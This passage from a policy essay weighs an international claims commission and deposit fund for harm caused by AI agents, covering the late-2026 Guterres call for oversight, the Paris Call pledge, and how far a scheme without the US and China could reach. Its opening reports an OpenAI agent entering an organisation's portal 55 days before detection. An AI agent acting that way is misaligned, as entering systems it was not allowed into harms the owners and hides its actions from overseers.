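OpenAI's agent entered the portal 55 days before its security team had a record of it, and no claims procedure, including the commission's, could have shortened that delay. The case is also easy because OpenAI admits what happened. If it had denied running the agent, the expert would have had to compare the portal's logs with the fingerprints and records of several companies, and the case could have taken a year or more.

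### Where governments stood in late 2026

In a speech on 23 November 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). A year may be enough to agree on principles, but it is very unlikely to be enough to bring a treaty into force, given that the Council of Europe convention had one ratification almost two years after it opened for signature.

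Two weeks earlier, on 9 November, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France and Canada were among the countries, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The text sets no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's report *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

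The promise to share alerts could still help victims. A company that has agreed to warn other signatories about an incident will find it harder to justify not warning the organisation its agent broke into. But the pledge does not create a body to hear claims, and a company that breaks it loses only some goodwill.

### Whether it can work without the rival powers

The most serious objection to any new mechanism is that the United States and China will not accept a foreign body's judgment of their leading companies. Each sees AI as a source of national power and would suspect the other of using claims to slow its progress or learn its secrets. Villalobos and Maas also warn of two competing regimes, one led by the United States and its allies and the other by a coalition of countries in the global South, perhaps with China's support.

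The objection is strongest against treaties meant to prevent a catastrophe. Scholefield and colleagues think their treaty would need both countries to be effective, and the draft treaty against superintelligence treats a single outsider's success as a danger to everyone. Compensation depends less on everyone joining. If 40 countries ran a claims commission and China stayed out, the victims of companies inside the scheme would still receive their money.

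Past claims commissions are mixed evidence on whether states would consent to one for AI harm. Iran and the United States agreed to a tribunal at a time of open hostility because each wanted something the other held. Rival powers might therefore accept a commission for one serious AI incident even if they refused a permanent one. The UN Compensation Commission, by contrast, depended on the Security Council, which could not impose such a body on the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France because each can veto its resolutions.

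A partial scheme would have leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic because both sell in Europe, and the EU could make joining a condition of continuing to do so. Scholefield and colleagues describe a related proposal by Trager and others, under which an international organisation would certify countries that met AI standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. That would put more pressure on outsiders, but it would also risk a trade war. A modest deposit, by contrast, gives a company little reason to leave a market the size of the EU.

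The American government might still object, as it has to European fines, and portray a compulsory deposit as another tax on American companies. Members could answer that the money goes only to people who prove a loss, that European developers pay on the same terms, and that American victims may claim too. These arguments may not persuade the White House, but American companies whose systems have been damaged would have a reason to support the scheme.

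A scheme that only some countries join would not reach companies with no customers in those countries, agents run by governments, or people who run downloaded models on their own machines. A shared fund could cover some of the damage from downloaded models, but member countries would then be paying for harm that outsiders caused. They would probably limit the fund to victims in their own territory, which would give other governments a reason to join.
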